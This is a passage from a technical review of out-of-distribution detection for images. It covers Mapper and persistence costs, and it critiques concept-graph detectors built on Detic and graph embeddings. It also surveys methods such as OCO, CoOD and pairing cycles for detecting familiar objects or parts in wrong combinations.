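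Mapper turns a cloud of points into a viewable graph. It assigns each point a number, such as its distance from the centre, and divides the range of that number into overlapping intervals. It then clusters the points in each interval. Each cluster becomes a node, and an edge joins two clusters that share points. *Chemical Mapper* uses such graphs to explore how a model represents chemicals, and notes that other researchers use them to interpret the activations of neural networks. An OOD detector based on Mapper would need a rule for when a new image belongs to none of the clusters. The natural rule is a limit on the image's distance to the clusters, so the detector would again need to be compared with feature-space detectors.

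### The cost of lifetimes and loops

The amount of computation depends mainly on whether the method needs loops. For 150 images, H0 requires at most the 11,175 distances between pairs. H1 also requires triangles, of which there can be 551,300, and H2 would add about 20 million tetrahedra. A set of 10,000 images has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triangles. In the worst case, the standard algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the number of building blocks. Doubling the number of images multiplies the triangles by about eight, so it could multiply the time by about 500.

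In 2020, Naitzat and colleagues needed between a few tens of seconds and 30 minutes to compute a single count for one point cloud. The full persistence calculation, which they used to choose the scale, took more than 80 minutes. They ran these jobs on 12 processor cores, with clouds of 2,600 to 11,250 points. Training one of their networks took at most ten minutes. They considered the full analysis of collections such as CIFAR-10 largely infeasible.

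Ripser, a program by the mathematician Ulrich Bauer, has made such calculations much more practical. It computes the persistence diagram of a Vietoris–Rips complex without storing the whole complex. It generates triangles and larger building blocks only when it needs them, and quickly pairs off many that have no effect on the diagram. The result is exact, but the number of possible triangles still grows with the cube of the number of images. Using small samples avoids this growth. Even 50,000 samples of 150 images each contain at most 28 billion triangles in total, a sixth of the number in one set of 10,000 images.

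A single-image score based on H0 would take much less computation. After an image is added to a reference set, the new minimum spanning tree can contain only edges from the old tree and edges to the new image. With 10,000 reference images, that leaves 19,999 edges to consider, and most of the work is computing 10,000 distances, which a simple nearest-neighbour search also needs.

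## Can an image be judged by a graph of the objects in it?

The coordinates of a feature vector have no names, so the distance between two vectors does not show what is strange about an image. Visual Concept Networks, a method by Ganguly and colleagues, judges an image by its concept graph, which is built from things a person can name. When trained on examples of both scenes, it distinguished churches from dining rooms about nine times out of ten, but it did little better than guessing on living rooms and dining rooms. Most of its scores look similar to those of a much simpler detector that counts the kinds of object in an image.

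### From a photograph to a graph

The method has six steps:

1. Choose a vocabulary of object names, such as the 80 names in COCO, a standard collection for training object detectors.
2. Run an object detector on the image. It draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a name from the vocabulary.
3. Make one node for every name in the vocabulary, whether or not the object appears. All images therefore have graphs with the same nodes.
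4. Draw edges only between the nodes of objects that appear in the image. Several pairs of the same kinds, such as three chairs and one table, produce several edges.
5. Turn the graph into a vector with a graph embedding.
6. Pass the vector to an ordinary classifier or to an outlier detector.

The object detector is Detic, which Zhou, Girdhar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Twenty-thousand Classes using Image-level Supervision*, developed at Meta and the University of Texas. Detic is an open-vocabulary detector, which means that the user can choose the names after training. It first proposes boxes that probably contain an object and computes a feature vector f for each box. It then computes a score for every name:

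scores = W · f

W has one row of numbers for each name. An ordinary detector learns these rows in training, so it can detect only its training classes. Detic instead computes the rows from the names with CLIP, the model for pictures and captions. To look for harpsichords, the user adds the row that CLIP computes for the word "harpsichord".

Drawing boxes by hand is slow, so collections with boxes are small. LVIS, which Zhou and colleagues used, has about 100,000 images and 1,203 classes. ImageNet-21K has 14 million images and about 21,000 classes, but only a label for each image. Detic trains on both. When a training image has a label but no box, Detic assigns the label to the largest proposed box. In a sample the researchers checked, the largest box covered the labelled object in 92.8% of cases, compared with 69.0% for an older method that relied on the network's own predictions.

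Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy with mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that measures how well a detector both finds and names objects. Detic scored 24.6 on 337 rare classes that had no boxes in its training data, compared with 16.3 when trained without the ImageNet labels and 25.5 for a detector trained with boxes for every class. On Objects365, a collection it had not trained on, Detic scored 21.5, compared with 31.2 for a detector that had. Detic was a strong open-vocabulary detector for 2022, but a concept graph built from its output will often have missing or wrong nodes.

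### What the edge weight measures

Ganguly and colleagues define two versions of the graph. In the unweighted version every edge has a weight of 1. In the weighted version, the weight depends on the two boxes:

weight = 1 + (distance between the centres) × (intersection over union)

Intersection over union is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two 10 by 10 boxes are offset sideways by 5, they share an area of 50 and cover 150, so their intersection over union is 1/3. Their centres are 5 apart, and the weight is 1 + 5/3, or about 2.67.

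| Sideways shift | Intersection over union | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| 6.67 | 0.2 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 500 | 0 | 1 |

The formula multiplies a number that grows as the boxes move apart by one that shrinks, so the weight rises and then falls, and different arrangements can get the same value. A bowl in the exact centre of a table's box has a weight of 1, and so does a bowl at the far end of the room. Boxes that do not touch get a weight of 1 at any distance, so the weight can show that a chair stands beside a table only if their boxes overlap.

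If the distance is measured in pixels, the weight also depends on the image's resolution. Doubling the resolution of the same scene makes the two boxes 20 by 20 pixels and puts them 10 pixels apart, which raises the weight from 2.67 to 4.33. Dividing the distance by the image's width would remove this effect. Using the distance and the overlap as two separate numbers would solve the other problem. Ganguly and colleagues do not say which version of the graph produced their results.

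### What each graph embedding can see

Ganguly and colleagues compared eight graph embeddings, for which they cited the Karate Club software library. Four of the eight show how differently such methods work.

Graph2Vec treats a graph as a text. Every node starts with a label. In each of two rounds, the method replaces each node's label with a code for that label and its neighbours' labels, so the codes describe a wider area around the node with each round. The codes serve as the words of the text, and a small model learns 128 numbers for each graph that predict which words it contains.

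FGSD computes a distance between every pair of nodes, based on how well the edges connect them. It then counts how many pairs fall into each of 200 distance ranges.

NetLSD models heat. If some heat starts at one node and spreads along the edges, the share that remains there after a given time depends on how the node connects to the rest. NetLSD computes the average of this share over all nodes at 250 moments:

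h(t) = average over i of exp(−λ_i · t)

The numbers λ_i are the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, a matrix that encodes the graph's edges.

FeatherGraph starts with two numbers for each node. In Karate Club's source code, the first is the logarithm of one plus the node's degree (its number of edges, or their total weight), and the second is its clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of neighbours that have an edge between them. The method computes sines and cosines of multiples of these numbers, averages them over each node's surroundings within one to five steps, and then averages over all nodes to produce 500 coordinates.

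None of these four uses the names of the nodes by default. Graph2Vec can use them if the user labels each node, but otherwise it starts from each node's degree, according to Karate Club's documentation. A picture with a bed, a lamp and a chair, all joined to one another, then has the same embedding as a street scene with a car, a person and a traffic light joined in the same way.

### Results with and without OOD examples

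Ganguly and colleagues used 100,000 images from each category and kept 20% for testing. In the main version, they trained logistic regression or gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees) on labelled images of both scenes. In the zero-shot version, they trained the embedding and a one-class support vector machine only on ID images. The support vector machine draws a boundary around most of its training points and treats anything outside as an outlier. The table shows the AUROC on test images with the COCO vocabulary.

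| Embedding | Church vs dining room, gradient boosting | Living room vs dining room, gradient boosting | Church vs dining room, ID only | Living room vs dining room, ID only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSD | 91.5% | 70.2% | 53.7% | 51.3% |
| FeatherGraph | 90.3% | 55.9% | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| Wavelet Characteristic | 90.3% | 55.9% | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| NetLSD | 90.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% | 53.9% |
| LDP | 90.3% | 55.9% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
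| SF | 90.3% | 55.9% | 38.5% | 51.9% |
| Graph2Vec | 88.7% | 55.6% | not reported | not reported |
| GL2Vec | 87.1% | 54.4% | not reported | not reported |

With labelled examples of both scenes, all eight embeddings worked fairly well on the far pair. On the near pair, FGSD with gradient boosting reached 70.2%, but every other combination of embedding and classifier, including all those with logistic regression, scored between 52.9% and 55.9%.

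Without OOD examples, the far score depended heavily on the embedding. FeatherGraph and Wavelet Characteristic reached 85.3%, while the other four ranged from 38.5%, well below chance, to 53.7%. Someone with only ID images could not tell that FeatherGraph was the right choice, so 85.3% is an optimistic estimate. On the near pair, no embedding did much better than chance.

The published formula for the one-class machine must contain a misprint. Setting all the unknowns to zero solves the problem as printed, and the machine would then give every image the same score. The software presumably used the standard formula, since some of the results are far from chance.

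Ganguly and colleagues also tried a Mahalanobis score on the graph embeddings. They report AUROC and AUPR of about 89% on the far pair but give no result for the near pair. They do not say which embedding they used, or whether they used a classifier trained on both scenes to turn the distances into decisions.

Some of their conclusions do not match these scores. They say Graph2Vec, GL2Vec and FGSD stood out on the far task, but Graph2Vec and GL2Vec had the lowest scores with gradient boosting. They also say gradient boosting consistently did better than logistic regression, but on the far pair with the COCO names, the two tied for five embeddings, and logistic regression was slightly better for Graph2Vec and GL2Vec.

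### Larger vocabularies and ImageNet

A longer list of object names lets the detector describe a scene in more detail. Ganguly and colleagues compared four such lists, apparently using Graph2Vec, since the COCO scores match Graph2Vec's.

| Vocabulary | Number of names | Far pair, logistic regression | Far pair, gradient boosting | Near pair, logistic regression | Near pair, gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
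| COCO | 80 | 88.8% | 88.7% | 55.4% | 55.6% |
| Objects365 | 365 | 84.3% | 89.6% | 58.4% | 58.9% |
| OpenImages | 500 | 83.9% | 88.4% | 59.2% | 59.6% |
| LVIS | over 1,200 | 86.2% | 88.4% | 59.8% | 60.1% |

Using fifteen times as many object names raised the near score by less than five points, a small gain if the detector uses the objects' identities. The near score was also oddly low with the COCO names, which include both "couch" and "dining table". A detector that used those two names should already separate many living rooms from dining rooms.

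Gradient boosting with Graph2Vec sorted ImageNet pictures into broad WordNet groups with a test accuracy of 60.9%. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 60.5% on test images but 100% on its training images, so it clearly overfit. These accuracies are hard to judge without knowing the number of groups and the size of the largest one. If half the pictures belonged to one group, always choosing that group would give 50% accuracy.

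### Do the embeddings only count kinds of object?

In the far test, SF, NetLSD, FeatherGraph, LDP and Wavelet Characteristic have identical scores to two decimal places. This holds for AUROC, AUPR and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), for training and test images, and for both classifiers. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that the methods may extract similar features from the graphs. A more specific explanation can be inferred, but they did not test it.

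Suppose a graph has one node for each of COCO's 80 object categories, and an unweighted edge joins every pair of categories that appear in the image. If m categories appear, their nodes all connect to one another and the other 80 − m nodes have no connections. Two images with the same m therefore have the same graph apart from the node names. An embedding that ignores the names must give both images the same vector, so the vector depends only on m.

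The library's documentation and code support this explanation:

- In FeatherGraph, all m connected nodes have the same degree and the same clustering coefficient. Karate Club's source code for Wavelet Characteristic starts from the same two numbers, which fits the identical scores of these two embeddings even without OOD examples.
- Karate Club's source code for NetLSD uses only the eigenvalues. For such a graph, the value m/(m − 1) occurs m − 1 times and all the others are zero.
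- Karate Club's source code for FGSD would find three kinds of pair (both objects present, one present or neither), with distances and counts that depend only on m.
- Karate Club's source code for GL2Vec switches node labels off, so this method could not use the names even if the user supplied them.

Ganguly and colleagues do not mention attaching names to the nodes. They report five evaluation points for Wavelet Characteristic and a vector of 1,000 numbers, but only 25 points produce a vector of that length. The library's documentation gives the default as five, while its code uses 25, which suggests that they used the default settings.

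A count would also explain the gap between the two tasks. Photographs of church exteriors probably contain few of the COCO objects, whereas a dining room may contain chairs, a table, bowls, a vase and a clock. Living rooms and dining rooms probably contain similar numbers of kinds of object. If the best rule is a single cut-off on m, both classifiers should find it with any embedding that preserves m, and their scores should be identical. On the near pair, gradient boosting again scored the same with all five embeddings, while logistic regression did slightly worse with NetLSD and LDP. This is also expected, because logistic regression is more sensitive to how a vector encodes a number.

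The FGSD result is the main evidence that the graphs contain more than the count m. If every graph contained only m, gradient boosting could not reach 70.2% with FGSD on the near pair and 55.9% with the other five. Something else must have distinguished the graphs, perhaps the edge weights or repeated edges. However, NetLSD and FeatherGraph can also use edge weights, so it is unclear why only FGSD would benefit. The experiment is worth repeating with the graphs published, since this result is the only sign that the method can separate similar rooms.

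One could easily test this explanation directly by using the number of kinds of object in each image as the detection score and computing its AUROC. If the AUROC is about 90% on the far pair and 56% on the near pair, most of the embeddings add nothing beyond that count.

### Scores that do not look like AUROC

Another oddity in the results without OOD examples is that AUROC and AUPR are the same to four decimal places in all twelve rows. The two measures weight errors differently, so they rarely agree exactly. If the detector gives yes-or-no answers and the test has equal numbers of ID and OOD images, they agree only when there are no false alarms or when the detector is exactly at chance. Neither case allows a score below 50%, but five of the twelve scores are below it. If the detector gives graded scores, the two measures could agree by coincidence in one row, but they are very unlikely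 to do so in all twelve. Most likely, someone entered one measure in both columns. The 85.3% could then be an AUPR, and the true AUROC might differ by a few points, but the near scores would still be close to chance.

The scores from the version trained on both scenes also seem to come from yes-or-no answers. AUROC should use a graded score, such as the classifier's probability. With yes-or-no answers, it becomes the average of the share of OOD images flagged and the share of ID images accepted. On the far test, the five tied embeddings have an AUROC of 90.3%, an AUPR of 86.4% and an F1 score of 90.4%. If one category made up 50.3% of the test images, a classifier that flagged 90.6% of that category and 10.0% of the other would produce all three scores. With the same mix, flagging 74% of the first category and 62% of the other would produce the near test scores (55.9%, 53.5% and 62.8%).

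If this is right, the published figures are closer to accuracies than to AUROCs, and graded scores would probably have produced higher values. Comparing these figures with an AUROC for MSP from another paper could be misleading. The published figures could be recomputed from the probabilities that the classifiers already produce, without new training.

### The missing comparison with a plain list

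Ganguly and colleagues compare their embeddings only with one another. The most informative control would be a list of the detected objects without any edges. If every pair of objects present has an edge in the unweighted graph, the edges follow from the list and add no information to it, even for an embedding that keeps the objects' names. Repeated edges show how many objects of each kind appear, but a list with counts would show that too. Only the edge weights describe how the objects are arranged, and they do so poorly.

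A plain list of the objects in a photograph can work well for recognizing the type of room. Heikel and Espinosa-Leal (2022), in *Indoor Scene Recognition via Object Detection and TF-IDF*, trained an object detector to find 90 kinds of indoor object. For each photograph, they counted the objects of each kind and gave more weight to kinds that appear in few photographs, a text-search technique called TF-IDF. A random forest then chose among eight room types, including bedroom, kitchen, living room and dining room. It classified 83.6% of 800 test images correctly, compared with 12.5% expected from random guessing. When it used only the presence or absence of each kind of object, it classified 81.3% correctly.

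This task differs from separating two LSUN categories, and some rooms, such as bathrooms, are probably easy to recognise. But choosing among eight rooms is generally harder than choosing between two, and using the list gave the right answer far more often than most of the concept graphs did on their near pair. The object names seem to contain much of the information that the graph embeddings discard.

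The arrangement of objects may still help a classifier that already has a list of them. *Home Robot Interaction Based on EEG Motor Imagery and Visual Perception Fusion* (2025) describes a scene classifier that reached over 75% accuracy using the presence and number of each kind of object. It did best when it also used the detector's average confidence and statistics on where the objects appeared in a grid. Adding one kind of information at a time shows how much each contributes.

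Tests of concept graphs should compare four out-of-distribution detectors on the same images, with the same object detector and classifier behind each. The first would use only the number of kinds of object, the second the list of object names, the third that list with positions, and the fourth the graph. A standard method such as MSP or a nearest-neighbour score, applied to an ordinary image classifier, should also run on the same pairs of scene types. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the 56% result on living rooms against dining rooms reflects a weak method, errors in the scene labels or a nearly impossible task.

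### What dependence on an object detector costs

Missing an object damages a concept graph more than a list of the objects. If an image contains five kinds of object, all joined to one another, the graph has ten edges. Missing one kind removes one of the five entries from the list but four of the ten edges from the graph. If the detector has an 80% chance of finding each kind, independently of the others, it finds all five about a third of the time.

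The number of objects also depends on the confidence threshold above which the detector reports a box. When Heikel and Espinosa-Leal raised the threshold from 0.001 to 0.5, the average number of objects per image fell from 299 to about 10, and a third of the images had none. Accuracy at classifying rooms fell from 83.6% to 55.9%. At a threshold of 0.75, only 15% of images had any objects and accuracy was 25.6%. The lowest threshold worked best, even though many of its boxes must be wrong. Heikel and Espinosa-Leal suggest that a mistake can be informative if it occurs consistently in one type of room. Ganguly and colleagues do not report a threshold, so it is unclear how sensitive their results are to it.

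Poor image quality has a similar effect. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested six open-vocabulary detectors, not including Detic, on degraded images. Pixelation reduced the COCO score of one version of GLIP from 46.6 to 26.2 mAP, and that of a YOLO-World model from 45.4 to 10.1. Accuracy fell more for small objects than for large ones. The detectors stayed robust in images with one or two objects, but the losses grew once there were more than three. A concept graph should be most useful for scenes with many small objects, so these losses affect the images where it matters most. If an out-of-distribution detector mainly counts kinds of object, it may mistake a blurred dining room for a church, and so treat a covariate shift as a semantic one.

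A deeper problem is that an unfamiliar object may never enter the graph. Detic can assign only the names in the vocabulary, so it may ignore an object that has no suitable name there or give it the name of something similar, much as an image classifier does with an unknown class. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that the detector should ideally recognise the things likely to appear in OOD images, which requires the user to guess in advance what they will be. A very large vocabulary makes the guess easier, but Zhou and colleagues warn that open-vocabulary detection has no guarantees on "extreme domains".

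A detector can also miss an object when it has the right name for it. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to paint unusual objects, drawn from WordNet and ChatGPT, into street photographs. Open-vocabulary detectors could overlook these objects, and whether they did depended more on where an object was than on what it was. If the detector overlooks an object on the road, the concept graph is the same as it would be for an empty road.

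Detic was also trained on a lot of outside data, which complicates comparison with a detector that uses only the original classifier. This matters most for the ImageNet task, because Detic's training data included labelled ImageNet pictures and may have included some of the test images. Accuracy on this task was still only about 61%, which suggests that the conversion into a graph embedding loses much of what Detic learned about these pictures.

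## Can a detector notice familiar things in the wrong combination?

In a photograph of a person running along a motorway, the runner and the motorway are both familiar, and only the combination is wrong. *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Stricker and Rambach, 2026) uses a similar example to describe this kind of image. A concept graph should suit such cases, but the pairs of ordinary rooms used to test Visual Concept Networks did not include any.

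Newer detectors can often identify objects that do not belong together, but they are much less reliable when the right objects are present and only their arrangement is wrong.

### Why separate scores for each part fail

Suppose a detector scores every subject and every place for strangeness, then adds the two scores. The numbers in brackets are the separate scores.

| | Track (3) | Motorway (1) |
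|---|---|---|
| Runner (1) | 4, normal | 2, wrong |
| Car (2) | 5, wrong | 3, normal |

The car on the track gets the highest total of the four pictures, but the runner on the motorway gets the lowest. The detector ranks two of the four normal–wrong pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 50%. The AUROC over these four pictures would be 50% with any scores, because each subject and each place appears once in a normal picture and once in a wrong one, which gives the two groups the same total. Multiplying positive scores instead of adding them gives the same result.

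How much a detector needs to know depends on what is wrong with the picture.

| What is wrong | Example | Parts judged one by one | Complete list of parts | List with positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown part | A cup with a propeller | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| The company | A toaster beside a giraffe | Not enough | Enough | Enough |
| The arrangement | A cup with its handle inside | Not enough | Not enough | Enough |

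Positions or named relations are necessary only when the list itself looks normal.

### Early detectors based on likelihoods and rules

A scene graph contains the objects in a picture and named relations between them, such as man–wearing–shirt. Garg, Dhamo and colleagues (2021), in *Unconditional Scene Graph Generation*, trained a network on about 58,000 of these graphs, with 150 kinds of object and 50 kinds of relation. The network adds one object at a time and predicts its relations to the earlier ones. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives the probability of the whole graph, and the anomaly score is

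score = −log p(graph)

For example, if "wearing" has a 50% probability between a man and a shirt, it adds 0.7 to the score. If the graph has the shirt wearing the man, and that relation has a 0.1% probability, it adds 6.9. The score can therefore detect unusual relations between objects as well as objects that rarely appear together. But no step can lower the score, so an ordinary kitchen with many objects may score higher than a strange scene with two. Dividing by the number of steps would reduce this problem.

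Acharya and colleagues (2022) developed a graph contextual reasoning network to find out-of-context objects in photographs. According to Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, it models which objects appear together and where they are relative to each other. Mishra and colleagues list its accuracy as 84.85% on COCO-OOC, a benchmark of altered COCO scenes. They argue that many objects in this benchmark are physically implausible, so low-level visual cues may be enough to detect them.

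Another approach is to write down the permitted combinations. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier used separate networks to recognise the type, colour and shape of a German traffic sign. One rule is that a stop sign must be a red octagon. The rules allow 43 of the 1,720 possible combinations. If an image breaks a rule, the detector flags it. Otherwise, the score is a weighted sum of the networks' MSP-based OOD scores.

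This detector did significantly better than established ones, and better than the same networks without the rules. However, the OOD images were textures, scenes and other unrelated photographs. The test did not include a blue stop sign or any other forbidden combination of familiar parts.

In a second experiment, which took its rules from WordNet (for example, a gibbon is an ape, and an ape is not a monkey), other detectors often did better. Kirchheim and colleagues found that the class network had misclassified 46.8% of the familiar primates that the rules rejected, compared with 18.6% of all familiar primates. The rules were correct, but the network gave them wrong inputs. Even if three networks are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one will be wrong on about 14% of familiar images. Because the rules permit so few combinations, most of these errors would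 break a rule.

### Objects in unfamiliar company

Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, learn the usual combinations from training images instead of writing rules. Their detector, OCO, is meant to improve near-OOD detection:

1. A vision transformer turns the image into a grid of features.
2. Slot attention divides the grid among six vectors, called slots, which compete for its regions. Ideally, each slot describes one object or part.
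3. A classifier assigns an ID class to each slot. Adding the slots' class scores gives the prediction for the whole image.
4. During training, the method records every pattern with more than one class, including the number of slots for each class, such as four for "dog" and two for "cat".
5. For a new image, it checks whether the pattern is in this record and chooses one of three scores.

In the formulas below, P is the top probability for the whole image, p the highest probability from any slot, and q the highest slot probability for another class in the pattern. A higher score means a more familiar image. (The middle formula is a simplified form of the published one, and assumes that the dominant class is the one with the most confident slot.)

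| Pattern | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One class in all slots | P × p | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Several classes, already recorded | Average of 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) over the other classes | 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92 |
| Several classes, not recorded | p | 0.80 |

A recorded combination raises the score, but an unrecorded one does not lower it below p. If a slot recognises a dog with 99% confidence, the image scores at least 0.99 whatever known object is next to the dog. OCO can therefore help detect unknown objects that make the slots uncertain, but it is poorly suited to detecting clearly recognisable objects in the wrong combination.

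It is also unclear whether the patterns describe objects that appear together, because one ambiguous animal can fill several slots, some classified as one species and some as another. Dai and colleagues found that classes in the same pattern tend to be close in WordNet, with a rank correlation of 0.43, which they take as a sign that the patterns make sense. But we would expect this closeness if many of the patterns came from confusion between classes, and objects that share a scene, such as a boat and a lighthouse, need not be similar in meaning.

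OCO had the highest average AUROC over five OOD sets for ImageNet-1K. With a supervised vision transformer (ViT), it scored 86.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best of nine other detectors. With DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels, it scored 87.8%, compared with 87.0% for the next best detector. The near-OOD results depended on the network.

| Network and near-OOD set | OCO, AUROC | Best of nine others, AUROC |
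|---|---|---|
| ViT, SSB-hard | 73.2% | 72.1% |
| ViT, NINCO | 81.8% | 79.9% |
| DINOv2, SSB-hard | 72.1% | 76.2% |
| DINOv2, NINCO | 81.3% | 81.5% |

In an ablation on ImageNet-200, dividing the image into parts helped more than knowing which parts belong together. Requiring the slots to reconstruct the image's features, which keeps them tied to objects, raised AUROC from 90.8% to 92.8% without the patterns. Adding the three pattern-based scores raised it only to 93.7%. Without the reconstruction requirement, those scores lowered AUROC from 90.8% to 89.4%.

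Labelled photographs provide a more direct measure of company. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, computed how often 80 kinds of object appear together in 117,266 COCO images, using normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(a, b) = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ] / [ −log p(a, b) ]

Suppose two objects each appear in 10% of images. If they were independent, they would appear together in 1% of images and have an NPMI of 0. If they appear together in 5%, their NPMI is 0.54, and if they appear together in only 0.1%, it is −0.33. Dividing by −log p(a, b) keeps NPMI between −1 and 1, which makes rare and common objects comparable.

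Gairola and colleagues measured how well models recognise an object beside typical partners (the top fifth by NPMI) and atypical ones (the bottom fifth), but did not test OOD detection. Scores were 5.4 to 11.0 points lower with atypical partners. The gap was 9.5 points for CLIP and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, a similar model trained on about five times as many captioned images, so more training data did not necessarily help.

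Any detector that first needs a list of objects has a problem when the recogniser misses objects in unusual settings. If the recogniser overlooks a cow because it is on a beach, the list contains only ordinary beach objects and the scene looks normal. Recognition errors are therefore more likely in the unusual scenes that the detector is meant to catch.

Pasting objects into new surroundings during training can reduce this dependence. For a fine-tuned DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the gap on generated scenes was 22.2 points with standard training and practically zero with XPaste, an existing pasting method. Gairola and colleagues also proposed deliberately choosing atypical partners. Combined with XPaste, this raised accuracy on pairs that never appear together in COCO's training images from 95.0% to 96.1%.

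### Changed parts and changed arrangements

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoOD, a method that looks for unfamiliar combinations of parts within a single object. CoOD uses CLIP and needs no further training. A language model lists the visible parts of each ID class, such as the handle and body of a basket. CoOD locates these parts in the image, blurs everything else, and computes a feature vector for each part. It then combines two scores, both higher for familiar images.

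The component shift score (CSS) measures whether the parts look right:

CSS = max over classes y of [ p(y | image) × average over parts of p(part | its region) ]

If CLIP gives "basket" a probability of 80% and its three parts 90%, 70% and 20%, the parts average 60% and the score is 0.48. The wrong third part lowers the score even though the whole picture looks like a basket.

The compositional consistency score (CCS) measures whether the parts are in the right places. CoOD selects characteristic points on each part and pairs them with points in a sample of training images. It then finds the transformation, typically affine, that best moves one set of points onto the other. An affine transformation can shift, rotate, stretch or skew the whole object, so a change of viewpoint should cost little. If d is the distance that remains between two paired points, the score is

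CCS = max over classes of [ average over pairs of exp(−d²) × feature similarity ]

A pair with a similarity of 0.9 contributes 0.9 if the points coincide and 0.33 if they are one unit apart. The final score is CSS + α × CCS, with α around 0.2 for fine distinctions and 0.5 for coarse ones.

The table compares CoOD with MCM, a version of MSP for CLIP, and with CoOD-F, a faster variant of CoOD. CoOD-F uses the same list of parts but only whole-image features, and it has no arrangement score.

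| Test | MCM, AUROC | CoOD-F, AUROC | CoOD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K against scenes, textures and plants | 90.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| Known against unknown bird species (CUB) | 75.4% | 92.1% | 95.2% |
| ObjectNet photographs as ID | 89.3% | 92.0% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet classes with shared parts | 68.8% | 64.6% | 75.4% |
| Generated objects with a misplaced part | 54.5% | 81.1% | 94.2% |

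The improvement on birds is large, but it comes mostly from the parts themselves rather than their arrangement. In an experiment with standard part annotations, AUROC rose from 75.4% without parts to 95.8% with one part, where there is little arrangement to detect. It was 96.6% with four parts and 95.9% with twelve.

ObjectNet shows familiar kinds of objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. CoOD did not have the best result on this dataset. An older detector, ODIN, reached 95.1%, and a detector that uses additional labels for possible OOD objects reached 99.0%.

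The last two rows are closer to a test of composition. For the ImageNet test, Liu and colleagues grouped classes with similar parts, such as unicycle, tricycle, tandem and mountain bike. They treated one class at a time as ID and the rest of its group as OOD. CoOD did best, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the classes also differ in the number and appearance of their parts.

They therefore generated pictures of objects with one part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle inside, and matching pictures of the normal objects. CoOD's 94.2% is a strong result, but a threshold that kept 95% of the normal objects also accepted 46.4% of the altered ones. CoOD-F reached 81.1% without comparing positions, so the whole-image features must differ between the two groups. Those features may contain some information about the arrangement, or the generator may have changed something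 else. Running CSS and CCS separately on these pictures would show how much the arrangement score contributes.

CoOD processes 1.5 images per second, compared with 85 for CoOD-F. The faster version loses little accuracy on most OOD images, because they contain unfamiliar parts.

### Pairing cycles

A test of combinations is useful only if a detector cannot pass it by judging the parts separately. Zhou and Xiang (2026), in *Can the Parts Fool the Test?*, designed such a test for models that judge whether a caption matches an image, where the parts are the image and the caption. In a careless test, the correct captions might be worded naturally and the wrong ones clumsily, so a model could pass without looking at the image.

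A pairing cycle takes two images with their correct captions and compares these pairs with the wrong pairs made by swapping the captions. For example, a dog may stand to the left of a bicycle in one image and to the right in the other.

| | Caption A: "dog left of bicycle" | Caption B: "dog right of bicycle" |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | Correct | Wrong |
| Image 2 | Wrong | Correct |

If s is the model's score for a match, the test computes

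contrast = s(1, A) + s(2, B) − s(1, B) − s(2, A)

A positive contrast counts as correct, and zero counts as half correct. Suppose a model gives the images scores of 3 and 1, gives their captions scores of 2 and 5, and adds the two scores in each pair. The correct pairs then total 5 + 6 = 11 and the wrong pairs 8 + 3 = 11, so the contrast is zero. The contrast is always zero when a model adds separate values for image and caption, so such a model gets exactly 50%.

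Zhou and Xiang prove that a comparison cancels all such scores only if every image and every caption has the same total weight in the correct pairs as in the wrong pairs. Similar averages across a dataset are not enough. For two images and two captions, the contrast above and its multiples are the only formulas with this property.

The guarantee covers sums but not every score that ignores the relation between image and caption. Suppose a model scores each pair by the strangeness of its image or its caption, whichever is higher, and unusual photographs tend to have unusual captions. If the images have strangeness 5 and 1 and their correct captions 4 and 2, the correct pairs total 5 + 2 = 7 and the swapped pairs 5 + 4 = 9. The correct pairs get the lower total even though the score ignores whether each caption describes its image. Zhou and Xiang acknowledge more generally that cycles do not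 remove clues that depend on the pair, including which objects usually appear together.

CLIP was tested on COCO images, both directly and with a small model trained on its fixed features. In the strict tests, both objects appear in both images, so listing the objects is not enough to identify the right caption.

| What distinguishes the captions | CLIP | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Objects or general content | 99.7–100% | not compared here |
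| Left or right, reversed | 51.1% | 49.0% |
| Above or below | 52.7% | 65.9% |
| Relative size | 76.3% | 78.7% |

CLIP is nearly perfect when the objects differ but close to chance when only left and right do. The mathematics of the kind of score studied suggests why. The contrast depends on the differences between the two images' features and between the two captions' features, so if the image features barely differ between left and right, a more complex scoring formula cannot recover the information. Enlarging the small model did not improve its left–right result either. These findings apply to one older CLIP model, and other encoders may preserve more information about the arrangement.

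In another experiment, Zhou and Xiang made the negative training examples by prefixing correct captions with a phrase that called them negative examples. The resulting model reached an AUROC of 99.98% on validation captions marked in the same way, but only 88.2% on cycles without the phrase. The validation result was misleading because a model could recognise the marked captions from the phrase alone. Training directly on the cycle contrast gave 92.7%. A model trained on unmarked cycles with an ordinary classification loss scored only 88.5%, so most of the gap between 88.2% and 92.7% may come from the loss rather than the phrase.

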